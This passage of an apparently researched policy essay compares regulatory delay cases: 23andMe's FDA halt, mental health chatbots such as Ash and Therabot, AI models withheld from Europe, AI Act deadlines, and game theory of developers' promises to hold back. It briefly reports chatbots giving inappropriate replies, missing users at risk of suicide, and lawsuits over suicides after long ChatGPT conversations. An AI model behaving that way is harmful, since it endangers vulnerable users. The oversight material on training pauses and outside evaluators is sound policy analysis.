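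On 22 November 2013 the FDA ordered 23andMe to stop marketing the service immediately. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2013) mentions more than 14 meetings and hundreds of emails with the company, and notes that its website offered reports on 254 diseases and conditions. Officials worried most about the reports on BRCA genes and drug response. Some BRCA variants greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, so a false alarm could lead a woman to have unnecessary surgery, and a false all-clear could hide a real danger. A wrong result on drug response could lead a patient to change their dose of warfarin, a blood thinner that can kill at the wrong dose.

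This is the regulator's account, but 23andMe admitted that it had not met the agency's expectations on timing and communication. Stanford Law School's *The FDA Drops an Anvil on 23andMe* (2013) pointed out that continuing to sell could have been a crime. Within two weeks the company stopped giving health reports to new customers. It kept selling ancestry results, and the FDA did not fine it.

In February 2015, 15 months after the warning letter, the FDA authorised 23andMe's test for carriers of Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disorder, and exempted similar carrier tests from advance review. The company brought back carrier reports that October. In April 2017 the agency allowed reports on the risk of 10 conditions, including Parkinson's disease and late-onset Alzheimer's, and in 2018 it also allowed reports on three BRCA variants and certain drug responses.

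23andMe sold health reports for about six years without finishing the studies, then got an authorisation 15 months after it lost the right to sell them. The most likely explanation is that the ban made the studies worth finishing. Stern's research on device approval, discussed earlier, suggests that some of the earlier delay occurred because the product was the first of its type. But a slow procedure doesn't explain why the company stopped answering the FDA.

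23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Most customers had no reason to buy a second DNA test, the company had spent heavily on drug research, and in 2023 hackers took data on about 6.9 million customers. The bankruptcy came eight years after the FDA let the company sell risk reports again, so it is poor evidence of how much the halt harmed the company.

### What the rivals did

Most of the others stopped selling health results directly. By January 2011 Navigenics was offering its tests only through doctors and corporate wellness programmes, according to Bio-IT World's *Scripps Study* (2011). It left the consumer business after a larger company bought it in 2012. Pathway switched to tests that doctors ordered. By the time of the warning letter, Stanford Law School considered 23andMe the only substantial direct seller left.

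23andMe gained something by carrying on, since it had the market almost to itself for years. AncestryDNA, which started in 2012, took the safer route of selling family history instead of medical information, and by 2019 it had more customers than 23andMe.

The warning letter didn't deter everyone. *FDA Warns Three Companies Over DTC Genetic Tests* (Mezher, 2015) reported that in November 2015 the FDA wrote to three more companies that were selling unapproved tests to consumers. In December the agency wrote to two companies that sold tests for drug response, one of the uses that had most alarmed it in 2013.

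### What customers did with their results

Cinnamon Bloss and colleagues (2011), at the Scripps research institute in California, found no significant change in anxiety among people who took a Navigenics genetic test, though critics had expected frightening results to cause lasting anxiety. They enrolled 3,639 employees of health and technology companies, who bought the test at a discount, and 2,037 completed a follow-up about five and a half months later. Just over 90 percent showed no distress about the test. There was also no significant change in how much fat people ate or how much they exercised, and no significant rise in medical screening.

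The study has two weaknesses. Forty-four percent of the participants dropped out, and those who were most upset may have been more likely to leave. The participants were also volunteers with good jobs, many of them in health care.

Some of the claimed benefits are also doubtful. *Behavioural changes, sharing behaviour and psychological responses*, a systematic review, found that between 14 and 33 percent of customers reported healthier habits, depending on the study and the habit. But Bloss and colleagues measured diet and exercise by questionnaire before and after the test and found no such improvement. If the reports mostly left people unchanged, delaying them did the public little harm.

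Robert Green, a geneticist, and Nita Farahany, a law professor, argued in *Nature* in January 2014 that the FDA was overcautious. They cited data on more than 5,000 people who had little lasting distress after receiving genetic results. In one survey of about 1,000 customers, around 1 percent had changed a prescription medicine without consulting a doctor. They also cited a 23andMe study of 25 people who had first learned from the company that they carried a dangerous BRCA variant. Their news led 30 relatives to get tested, and 13 of them had the variant too.

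George Annas, a bioethicist, and Sherman Elias, a physician, disagreed with Green and Farahany. According to the Genetic Literacy Project, they thought the FDA had only required a company to show that its tests did what the company claimed. The disagreement is mainly about the burden of proof. Green and Farahany wanted the FDA to show harm before it intervened, but Duke Science & Society notes that it had relied on potential rather than actual harm.

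Green and Farahany's numbers are less reassuring than they look. More than 500,000 people had bought such tests by then, and 1 percent of them would be 5,000 people changing their medicines on their own, though many of those changes may have been harmless. In another survey, 5 to 9 percent of customers given a simple result mistook a raised risk for a lowered one, or the reverse. Surveys of mood also can't detect wrong results, the failure that worried the FDA most, because customers who receive one usually don't know it.

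### Results that were wrong

The best-known evidence on the accuracy of consumer genetic tests comes from Ambry Genetics, a clinical laboratory. *False-positive results released by direct-to-consumer genetic tests* (Tandy-Connor, Guiltinan and colleagues, 2018) covers 49 patients whose doctors sent samples to Ambry between 2014 and 2016 to check a consumer test's finding. Ambry confirmed 26 of the 43 variants it analysed and could not find the other 17, a false-positive rate of 40 percent. Sixteen of the 17 were in genes linked to cancer.

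The 40 percent figure exaggerates the error rate among all consumer results. Doctors ask for a second test when a result is alarming, and true dangerous variants are rare, so errors make up a large share of the alarming results. Ambry also sells the confirmation tests that the paper recommends. But the figure is still relevant to harm, because patients with alarming results are the ones at risk of unnecessary treatment.

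Most of these findings came from raw data, the file of genetic readings that a customer can download. Companies warn that they have not validated this data for medical use. Outside services will interpret the file for a small fee, and some add errors of their own. One patient's doctor suspected Ehlers–Danlos syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue, and an outside service had flagged five variants as raising the risk. Ambry classified four of the five as harmless and the fifth as of unknown significance. It also couldn't find one of the four harmless variants in the patient.

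Ambry confirmed all 13 cases of three BRCA variants that are common among Ashkenazi Jews. Outside those three, it confirmed four variants, all harmless, and all eight supposedly dangerous variants were false alarms. Before 2013, 23andMe's own BRCA report covered only the three common variants, the same ones the FDA authorised in 2018. So the false alarms that the FDA feared were much more likely in the raw data than in the report it stopped.

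The fear of false reassurance has better support. *Retrospective Cohort Study on the Limitations of Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Screening* found that testing for only the three variants misses 10 percent of dangerous BRCA variants in people of Ashkenazi descent and more than 90 percent of actionable findings in everybody else. FDA authorisation did not remove that limit, because a report can be accurate about the three variants and omit the rest. Customers have to read and understand the warning that comes with the report.

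### Did the halt prevent harm?

The halt protected new customers from reports that nobody had validated, including those on drug response, but earlier customers kept their reports and new ones could still download their raw data. 23andMe had about a million customers by mid-2015, so several hundred thousand people probably bought a kit during the halt and could take their data to an outside service for interpretation. Ambry received the cases in its study during and just after this period. Some involved older reports, but at least 10 of the 49 patients had used such a service.

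*False Alarms in Consumer Genomics Add to Public Fear* describes people who had surgery or other medical treatment after mistaken findings, and people who wrongly thought that they or their child had a potentially fatal heart condition. Nobody has compared the number of these cases with the number of customers, so it is impossible to say whether the FDA prevented more harm than it caused by withholding true results, such as those that reached the 13 relatives in the BRCA study.

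The halt's clearest benefit was indirect, as it got 23andMe to do the tests. To win its 2015 authorisation, the company compared results between laboratories and tried its reports on about 300 members of the public to see whether they understood them. The trial of the reports addressed the problem of customers reading results backwards. According to The Tan Sheet's *FDA Points To Premarket Clearance For Direct-To-Consumer Genetic Tests*, the company later credited the FDA's involvement with improving how it communicated with customers.

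23andMe could have run those studies in 2008 without a letter from the FDA. If it had simply held back its reports until the agency took a position, it would have waited until 2010 and then released the same untested product, as far as the agency allowed.

### The rule that a court struck down

In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to phase out its leniency towards laboratory-developed tests over four years. On 31 March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck it down, holding that a test run inside a laboratory is a professional service and that Congress had not given the FDA power over it. The agency withdrew the rule that September.

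The judgment did not concern consumer tests, to which the FDA had never extended its leniency, and a saliva kit is still a physical product. Still, a company that ran its own laboratory could make a stronger case today for something like the view the FDA rejected in 2010. That would not make patients any safer, because a false alarm about a cancer gene does the same damage whether a court classes the test as a device or a service.

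### Woebot closed and Ash launched

The same uncertainty now affects chatbots that talk to people about their mental health. In the United States, whether such a chatbot is a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for.

Woebot, which started on Facebook Messenger in 2017, led users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. People wrote all its replies in advance. In 2021 the FDA gave a related product for depression after childbirth a "breakthrough" designation, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). The designation speeds up review but is not an approval.

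The company closed the Woebot app on 30 June 2025. Aguilar (2025) reported that its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, and said they had been a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. The company's researchers had already run a small randomised trial of a generative version, which Campellone, Flom and colleagues describe in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*. Nobody had ordered Woebot to close, though, and it had operated for eight years without FDA authorisation. Darcy's explanation is also a founder's account of a business that failed. It does show that a company trying to become an authorised treatment can run out of money or give up before it gets an answer.

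Weeks later Slingshot AI released Ash, a generative chatbot, without first seeking authorisation. The company had raised $93 million and spent 18 months developing Ash, and 50,000 people had tested early versions, according to Tech Brew's *This well-funded chatbot wants to be your therapist* (2025). In its terms, the company denied providing mental health services and said it offered "self-help", which is a good-faith reading of the rules if people use the product that way. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Healthcare Brew (2025) that AI therapy apps in general are marketed as if they treat illness, though their fine print denies it, and that the FDA ought to regulate those that do.

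Ash went on sale in Britain in July 2025, and Slingshot withdrew it in January 2026. According to conference slides by Megan Coder of the Society for Digital Mental Health, Slingshot's chief executive told users that wellbeing products had no clear regulatory pathway. Coder attributed the withdrawal to this ambiguity, not to a safety failure. But Aguilar (2026), in *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?*, wrote that British rules leave little room for a company to avoid device regulation by labelling its product as wellness. If Aguilar is right, the rules were fairly clear and Slingshot disliked what they required.

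Slingshot then reported that, of the British users it surveyed, 27 percent turned to general-purpose AI and 26 percent used no support at all. *Generic AI or Nothing*, a survey of 393 British adults, also examined what users did after a wellbeing app was withdrawn that month. Slingshot's figures support its argument that withdrawal pushed people towards tools with fewer safeguards, and families have sued OpenAI over suicides that followed long conversations with ChatGPT. But Slingshot had an interest in that conclusion, some users may have relied on ChatGPT all along, and some of those who sought no support may not have needed any. The survey did not measure whether anybody's health got worse.

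British regulators have since published updated guidance on digital mental health products, and Arnold & Porter's *Virtual & Digital Health Digest* (2026) says it makes clearer which products count as medical devices. Ash was still on sale in the United States in August 2026, according to ClearHealthCosts (2026).

### What American guidance allows in 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its policy on low-risk wellness products. Under *General Wellness* (2026), the agency does not intend to examine a product if its maker intends it only for general wellness and it poses little risk to users. A company may claim that its software helps people relax or manage stress, but not that it helps treat an anxiety disorder. In *Digital Health Policy*, the law firm Foley & Lardner interpreted the revision as loosening the policy.

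Ash's marketing as round-the-clock emotional support is close to the permitted side of that line. It is harder to decide whether a chatbot is low-risk. The policy's examples of risky products include lasers, implants and devices that stimulate the brain with electricity, but no conversational software. A chatbot can't burn skin as a laser can, but it can miss a sign that someone is suicidal. The FDA also warned that falling under the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

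Two months earlier, in November 2025, the agency had asked its advisory committee of outside experts about a harder case, an imaginary prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. The committee gave advice on evidence before release and monitoring afterwards, according to Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025). In the FDA's summary, one speaker's list of hazards included missed crises, misread symptoms and poor therapeutic content. Moen's *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (2026) found that by 29 September 2026 the FDA had published no guidance in response and had authorised no generative AI product for a mental health condition. The agency's list of planned guidance included a document on the evidence such products need, but gave no date for it.

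The FDA can clear a language model for patients when it can limit the model's risks. Steptoe reported that in December 2025 the agency cleared UpDoc, a diabetes app in which the model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose under a doctor's plan. Therapy is harder to divide this way because the conversation is the treatment.

Illinois and Nevada banned the use of AI to treat mental health without waiting for the FDA, according to Fortune (2025). Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the team behind Dartmouth College's Therabot chatbot, objected that Illinois gives careful developers no clear way to prove that their products are safe. A developer that delays release there until it has permission could therefore wait indefinitely.

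### Harms that waiting prevents and harms that only testing finds

Waiting for the rules prevents harm when the rules would have banned or limited the product. 23andMe offered reports on 254 diseases and conditions in 2013, and most of them did not return in 2015 or 2017. If the company had waited, it would never have given those reports to anyone. Waiting also prevents irreversible harm, such as unnecessary surgery, during the months before a regulator acts.

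Delay does nothing about a fault that nobody has looked for. The trial of Therabot found faults that waiting for a legal definition would not have revealed. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) describes Therabot as the first generative AI mental health chatbot with clinical results in a published trial. The Dartmouth team randomly assigned 210 adults to use it for four weeks or to wait, and depression symptoms fell by about half, on average, among the depressed participants who used it. Staff read the messages and stepped in 15 times because a participant seemed to be at risk, for instance after mentioning suicide, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply.

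Slingshot and New York University researchers studied about 300 users of Ash, and Slingshot reports that the app improved their mental health. The study had no randomised comparison group, so some users might have recovered anyway. The Hemingway Report's *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study* notes the study's suggestion that users gradually stopped using the app once they felt better, which would be evidence against the fear of dependence. A study of a few hundred people over some weeks is too small to reveal a rare, serious harm.

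| Harm | How a developer could find it | Before release? |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm about a gene | Repeat the test in a clinical laboratory | Yes |
| False reassurance from a test of few variants | Compare it with full sequencing | Yes |
| Customer reads a result backwards | Try the report on ordinary readers | Yes |
| Chatbot gives a harmful reply | Supervised trial in which staff read messages | Common faults only |
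| Rare crisis that the chatbot misses | Monitor a large number of users | Rarely |
| Dependence after months of use | Follow users over time | Only in a long trial |

The last three rows are the best argument for an early but limited release, as long as someone monitors how users fare and can switch the product off. The consumer genetics companies reached hundreds of thousands of people, but outside researchers had to recruit volunteers to find out how customers were affected.

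Yara AI's founder, Joe Braidwood, closed the therapy chatbot partly because he had decided that the technology was too dangerous for people with serious mental illness, Fortune (2025) reported. Yara had run out of money in July 2025, and his doubts made him reluctant to pitch to an interested investor. A letter from a regulator could not have settled those doubts, because he questioned whether a model trained on the whole internet was the right basis for the product at all.

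## What delay costs in the market: AI models withheld from Europe

American AI companies have sometimes launched a model at home and kept it out of Europe, so Europe is a good place to study the effects of delay. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 percent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7 percent.

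Meta held back the most, about 26 percent of its releases in the EU and 15 percent in the UK. Delays became rarer over time. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market, though a few models went only to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that American national security measures, such as the one that made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone in June, may now be the greater obstacle for Europeans.

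These percentages give minor and major models equal weight. GovAI also checked which model ranked highest at each moment on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. The UK never had to wait for the leading model, but the EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

The dataset also covers only language models from those four companies. Fortune (2025) complained that Europeans were still waiting for OpenAI's video generator, Sora, and had waited for Apple's AI features. Sora reached the EU and the UK at the end of February 2025, less than three months after its American launch.

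### How GovAI assigned the causes

GovAI counted 68 delays and non-releases and tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or a product that was not ready in the right languages, which leaves three in neither group. The 68 cases appear to be the EU and UK figures added together, since 11 percent of 375 is about 41 and 7 percent is about 26. If so, a model that was late in both places would count twice.

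The researchers relied on public sources. A company's statement gives the reason it was willing to make public, but doesn't establish whether it would have launched on time under a clearer law. Blaming EU rules is less embarrassing than admitting that the German version doesn't work yet, so some of the 56 delays may have had other causes. The count may also miss delays caused by real legal worries, because a company that admits doubt about its own product could attract an investigator.

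Two patterns in the data depend less on the reasons companies gave. Models that handle images, audio or live video met more obstacles than text models, as expected if privacy law was the main cause, since a face or a voice can identify someone. The EU also had more delays than the UK, although both apply versions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower answers on how the law applies to language models. Language may also explain part of it, because a product that works only in English is more useful in the UK.

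GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the delays. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models covered only the last ten months of the period and were not enforceable until August 2026. The researchers cautioned that enforcement could still create barriers, according to Figueiredo's *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (2026).

The press had blamed the Act before, when the EU release of a new ChatGPT voice feature was delayed in 2024. It pointed to the Act's ban on systems that infer emotions, but as Taylor Wessing (2024) noted, that ban covers only workplaces and schools. OpenAI announced on 22 October that it would release the feature across the EU, though the Act had not changed.

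### Claude 3 Opus

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024. EU consumers could not use it on Claude's website until mid-May, but European businesses could build on it through Anthropic's programming interface from the first day.

The model was therefore available in Europe, and Anthropic's hesitation must have concerned the consumer service. A company that runs a public chatbot is directly responsible for the personal data that people type into it. Businesses that buy access take on much of that responsibility themselves, and they also pay more.

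Anthropic probably launched Claude in Europe when it finished its own preparations, since no European regulator had published a ruling on Claude that could have prompted the launch. OpenAI released GPT-4o in the same week, and European consumers got the Claude website at about the time its model stopped being the obvious best choice.

GovAI's figures measure delays in days, so they don't show how many people chose ChatGPT during those ten weeks and stayed with it. The lasting damage to Anthropic was probably small, because it has earned most of its money from businesses, which never lost access.

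### Meta's two delays

In June 2024 Meta was about to start training its models on public posts by European users of Facebook and Instagram. The Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta on behalf of the whole EU, asked it to wait, and Meta paused on 14 June. A month later Meta said it would also keep its next multimodal Llama models, which could handle images as well as text, out of the EU. It blamed "unpredictable" regulation, according to AFP's *Meta will delay latest AI in EU over 'unpredictable' regulation* (2024). According to Taylor Wessing, Meta explicitly linked its difficulties to the GDPR and to scrutiny from the Irish regulator.

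The Irish Data Protection Commission asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, whether companies could train AI models on personal data without asking each person's consent. In December 2024 the board said they may be able to, if they have a legitimate interest that people's own rights don't outweigh. Meta began training on European posts on 27 May 2025, more than eleven months after the pause began.

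In Britain the delay lasted three months. Meta explained its plan to users there more clearly, made it easier for them to object, and announced in September 2024 that it would go ahead. The British regulator had commented on the plan but stressed that it had not approved it. Under nearly the same law, informal comments therefore let Meta proceed about eight months sooner than a formal EU-wide opinion did. This is a better argument for talking to regulators than anything in the American events of June 2026, because the company and the question were the same in Britain and the EU.

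Meta's terms for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, and Llama 4, released in April 2025, denied people living in the EU and companies based there any rights to the image-reading models. Llama 4 came out four months after the board's opinion, so either the opinion had not settled Meta's legal worry or Meta also had other reasons for the exclusion.

Anyone could still download a copy, so the exclusion mostly affected European firms that had lawyers check licences. It also did little to limit what Europeans could do, because the French developer Mistral released Pixtral, an open-weight model that reads images, in the same month as Llama 3.2, and Alibaba's Qwen line included one too. Meta lost some European programmers to these rivals.

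Meta gave up very little money by withholding Llama from Europe, because it gave the models away. A GDPR fine, by contrast, can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which for Meta would have been about $5.4 billion on its 2023 sales. The Irish Data Protection Commission had already fined it €1.2 billion in May 2023 over transfers of data to the United States. Even a 1 percent chance of the maximum fine has an expected cost of $54 million. This made it easy to withhold an open-weight model, which may partly explain why Meta's rate of delay was the highest of the four.

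Meta had more to lose with its chatbot, Meta AI, and released it in the EU in March 2025 with fewer features than in America. Two months later, Meta said the assistant had a billion monthly users worldwide. A late start matters less for a company that can put its product inside apps people already open every day than for a start-up, which would have had to win those customers back individually.

### Apple's AI features

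In June 2024 Apple said it would withhold Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from European iPhones and iPads because of a different law, the Digital Markets Act. This competition law requires the largest platforms to let rivals' products work with theirs. Apple said that opening its system in that way could weaken privacy and security.

American iPhone owners got the first features on 28 October 2024, and Europeans got them on 31 March 2025. The European Commission had published decisions on how Apple must open the iPhone's software 12 days before the European release, but these dealt with matters such as notifications and pairing with other companies' devices, and Apple had already announced the April date in October. Unless the Commission had reassured it privately, Apple went ahead with the legal question about as open as it had been in June.

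Most Europeans would have waited anyway, because Apple Intelligence was available only in English at first. Apple added French, German, Italian and Spanish in the same update that brought it to Europe. The law therefore mainly delayed access for Europeans who were happy to use their phones in English.

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told investors in January 2025 that the iPhone 16 had done better, compared with the year before, in markets that had Apple Intelligence than in markets that didn't. This is the closest these cases come to a measure of lost sales, but it is weak evidence because Cook gave no figures and the markets without the features included China, where Apple was also losing customers to local phone makers. Apple's total sales in the region it calls Europe, which also includes India, the Middle East and Africa, rose 11 percent in that quarter, compared with 4 percent in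 the Americas. Any harm the delay did to Apple in the EU doesn't show in its regional results.

### The AI Act's timetable

Developers have more reason to worry about the AI Act from now on. EU legislators set the Act's dates in 2024 and moved several of them in July 2026, in an amendment often called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Duties | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, but a new ban on AI-made intimate images without consent applies from 2 December 2026 |
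| Duties on makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-made content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Regulators missed AI Act deadlines before firms did. The European Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline to explain how firms can tell whether their systems count as high-risk. Two European standards bodies had already missed their autumn 2025 deadline for the technical standards and were aiming for the end of 2026, according to Andrews's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*. Some countries had also struggled to appoint anyone to enforce the rules.

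The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk AI on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) reported that more than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because the guidance and standards were missing. They got a delay of 16 months for most uses and 12 months for AI inside products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) attributes the delay to standards and national authorities not being ready on time.

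It came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). Raposo (2026) argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. That is too harsh, because Brussels could hardly enforce standards nobody had written. But if the standards are late again, firms will face the same problem in late 2027.

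### Who gains when the deadline moves

Suppose a firm selling hiring software had to choose in January 2026 between spending 3 million to be ready for an August deadline and waiting in the hope that the deadline would be postponed. If it was postponed, waiting would save the firm about 0.4 million in interest at 10 percent a year, and perhaps another 1 million in rework caused by late guidance. If the deadline held, being unprepared would cost the firm an extra 5 million in fines and lost sales. Waiting is the better choice only if the firm is at least 78 percent sure of a postponement.

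Few firms could have been that sure in January. The Commission had promised in the summer of 2025 to keep to the timetable, then proposed the change that November. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Andrews that everybody was scrambling to work out which deadlines would hold. By the time the draft guidelines appeared in May, the EU institutions had provisionally agreed on the new dates, which removed most of the uncertainty.

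The firms that waited came out ahead this time. Those that had prepared lost some money, but most of their work will still be useful. They will need their data documentation and bias tests in 2027, and customers may ask for them sooner. The greater harm is to compliance with the next deadline. A firm that complied on time in 2026 and watched its competitors get 16 extra months will be slower to start in 2027, and if enough firms react that way, the authorities may again find that industry isn't ready.

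The Act also gives firms a reason to launch early. When a firm lawfully puts a high-risk system on the EU market before the new date, the duties apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A maker of hiring software therefore has an incentive to launch by 1 December 2027 and avoid significant design changes afterward.

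This incentive is awkward because fixing a system's bias might count as a significant change and trigger all the duties at once. The exemption also wouldn't last long for many AI products. Upstart's lending model changed too fast for a no-action letter, and a model that its developer retrains every few months would probably lose this exemption for the same reason.

Frontier developers face a different calculation because the amendment did not change their dates. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

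The Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Waiting to publish looks like the worse choice, though many developers seem to have waited. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 summaries in the first week of enforcement and 20 models that still seemed to lack one. That count is preliminary and leaves out models whose enforcement date is in 2027. If it is roughly right, about a third of the models that needed a summary lacked one a year after the duty began.

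Withholding a model from European customers may not avoid these duties either. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the Act may cover a model that its developer never releases publicly. A company that uses an unreleased model internally can't assume that the Act doesn't apply.

### Legal risk or lobbying?

Pollman and Barry described firms that win over users and then ask them to demand a change in the law. A company can also try to enlist people who don't have the product. Each missing feature gives European users a reason to be annoyed with Brussels, and the companies have openly blamed EU regulation. In September 2024 Meta organised an open letter, signed by other companies and researchers, warning that inconsistent regulation would leave Europe behind in AI. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, criticised Apple instead, taking its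 announcement that it would hold back new features in Europe as an admission that they would shut out competitors.

There is good evidence that some of the legal risk was real. The Irish regulator intervened against Meta, and Italy's privacy authority had forced ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks in 2023. After seeing that, a company could have been careful with European data even if it had no lobbying motive.

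Apple's conduct is harder to interpret. From October 2024, it offered Apple Intelligence in the EU on Macs but not on iPhones or iPads. The Commission had applied the Digital Markets Act to the iPhone and the iPad but not to the Mac, so the pattern fits Apple's explanation. It fits the lobbying explanation equally well, because a company that wanted to discredit a law would also withhold features only from the products the law covers.

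The timing of the delays is better evidence of the companies' motives. The EU was negotiating the amendment from November 2025 to June 2026, which would have been a good time to withhold models to put pressure on legislators. Yet GovAI found no delayed or withheld public release by the four companies in the first five months of 2026. This may be because industry was getting its postponement without such threats, and because the change did not concern their general-purpose models. Still, the companies stopped withholding models once the privacy rules were clearer and competition meant that withholding risked losing them business, as we would expect if the earlier delays came mostly from a real legal problem that they could avoid without losing much business.

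The companies may still have overstated the problem. A firm can exaggerate a real risk when doing so is useful, and the announcements don't show how much is exaggerated. A company is more credible when it names the legal question holding it up and says what answer would let it launch. Meta came close to doing this when it paused training, and it resumed some months after the authorities gave an answer. Apple set a launch date without any public answer to the question it had raised, so its account deserves more suspicion.

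Whatever the motive, legislators are under pressure. John Lidiard, a GovAI researcher, told Markeviciute in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that policymakers should take delayed access into account when they write AI rules. In the summer of 2026, the European Parliament was considering looser data rules for AI developers. It is fair to count delayed access, but the harm it does depends on what Europeans could use instead. For most of these eight years they could use a rival's model of similar quality, so the delays caused them some inconvenience. An 11 percent rate of delay would be much more serious if the missing models were the only ones that could do something important, such as finding the flaws in a hospital's software before an attacker does.

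## Whether a promise to hold back can be believed

In the first section's example, the developer had no reason to go first if its rivals would wait too. The rivals could promise voluntary restraint, which means holding back a release or a training run when no law requires it, but the developer would still have to believe them.

### Why a bare promise fails

Suppose two firms each have a model ready and must decide whether to release it or wait. The table gives one firm's profit in arbitrary units, and the same numbers apply to the other firm.

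| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 3 | 1 |
| Firm releases | 5 | 2 |

Suppose a firm earns 5 by releasing and 3 by waiting if its rival waits, and 2 by releasing and 1 by waiting if its rival releases. The firm does better by releasing in both cases, and the rival reasons the same way, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait changes none of these payoffs, so neither firm has a reason to keep it.

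A firm gains at most 2 by breaking its promise, so a penalty above 2 makes waiting the better choice whatever the rival does. If a breach is detected only half the time, the penalty must exceed 4, and if it is detected one time in ten, the penalty must exceed 20.

Firms that face the same choice repeatedly can punish each other for breaking a promise to wait. Suppose each firm waits until the other breaks the promise, then releases in every later round. If a firm values next round's profit at a fraction d of this round's, keeping the promise is worth 3/(1 − d) and breaking it is worth 5 + 2d/(1 − d). Keeping it is at least as good when d is two-thirds or more. If a breach goes unnoticed for one extra round, d has to be at least about 0.82. The threat of punishment is weakest when the stakes are highest, because a developer that expects the next model to decide the whole contest cares little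 about later rounds.

### A race in which care slows a team down

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a more dangerous contest, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. More safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of a disaster, which hurts every team, is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

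Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake only by choosing safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the other team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The other team will therefore overtake if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can work this out, so it must keep s at or below Δ/e to stay ahead.

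With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4 and the chance falls to 60 percent. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader chooses complete safety. If two teams know they are exactly level, any enmity between them leads both to cut safety to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. This complicates verifying a promise, because a published score showing that two rivals are nearly equal could push both to cut corners. An auditor who reports only whether a firm kept its word reveals much less about its capabilities.

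The model leaves out contracts, regulators and repeated contests, and it assumes the first victory is final. Developers in 2026 release one frontier AI model after another, and a careless firm in third place can also do harm. But the model still explains how firms that sincerely fear a disaster could break a promise to be careful.

### What can take the place of a penalty

A developer can make a breach easier to spot by publishing what will trigger a pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes such a rule, which OpenAI adopted in August. Its monitoring tools must alert internal teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or test immediately. The deadline leaves staff little time to argue for continuing, but only OpenAI sees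 the alerts. Setting an end date for the pause also helps, because a rival may be more willing to match a wait of known length.

Outside evaluators make a breach more likely to be noticed. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to what he calls embedded evaluators. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, they have desks, company laptops and nearly the same access as internal risk staff, and they can publish their findings. If such evaluators raised the chance of detection from one in ten to nine in ten, the penalty needed in the two-firm game would fall from 20 to about 2.2. But a company that invites evaluators in can also remove them, unless a contract or a law protects their access.

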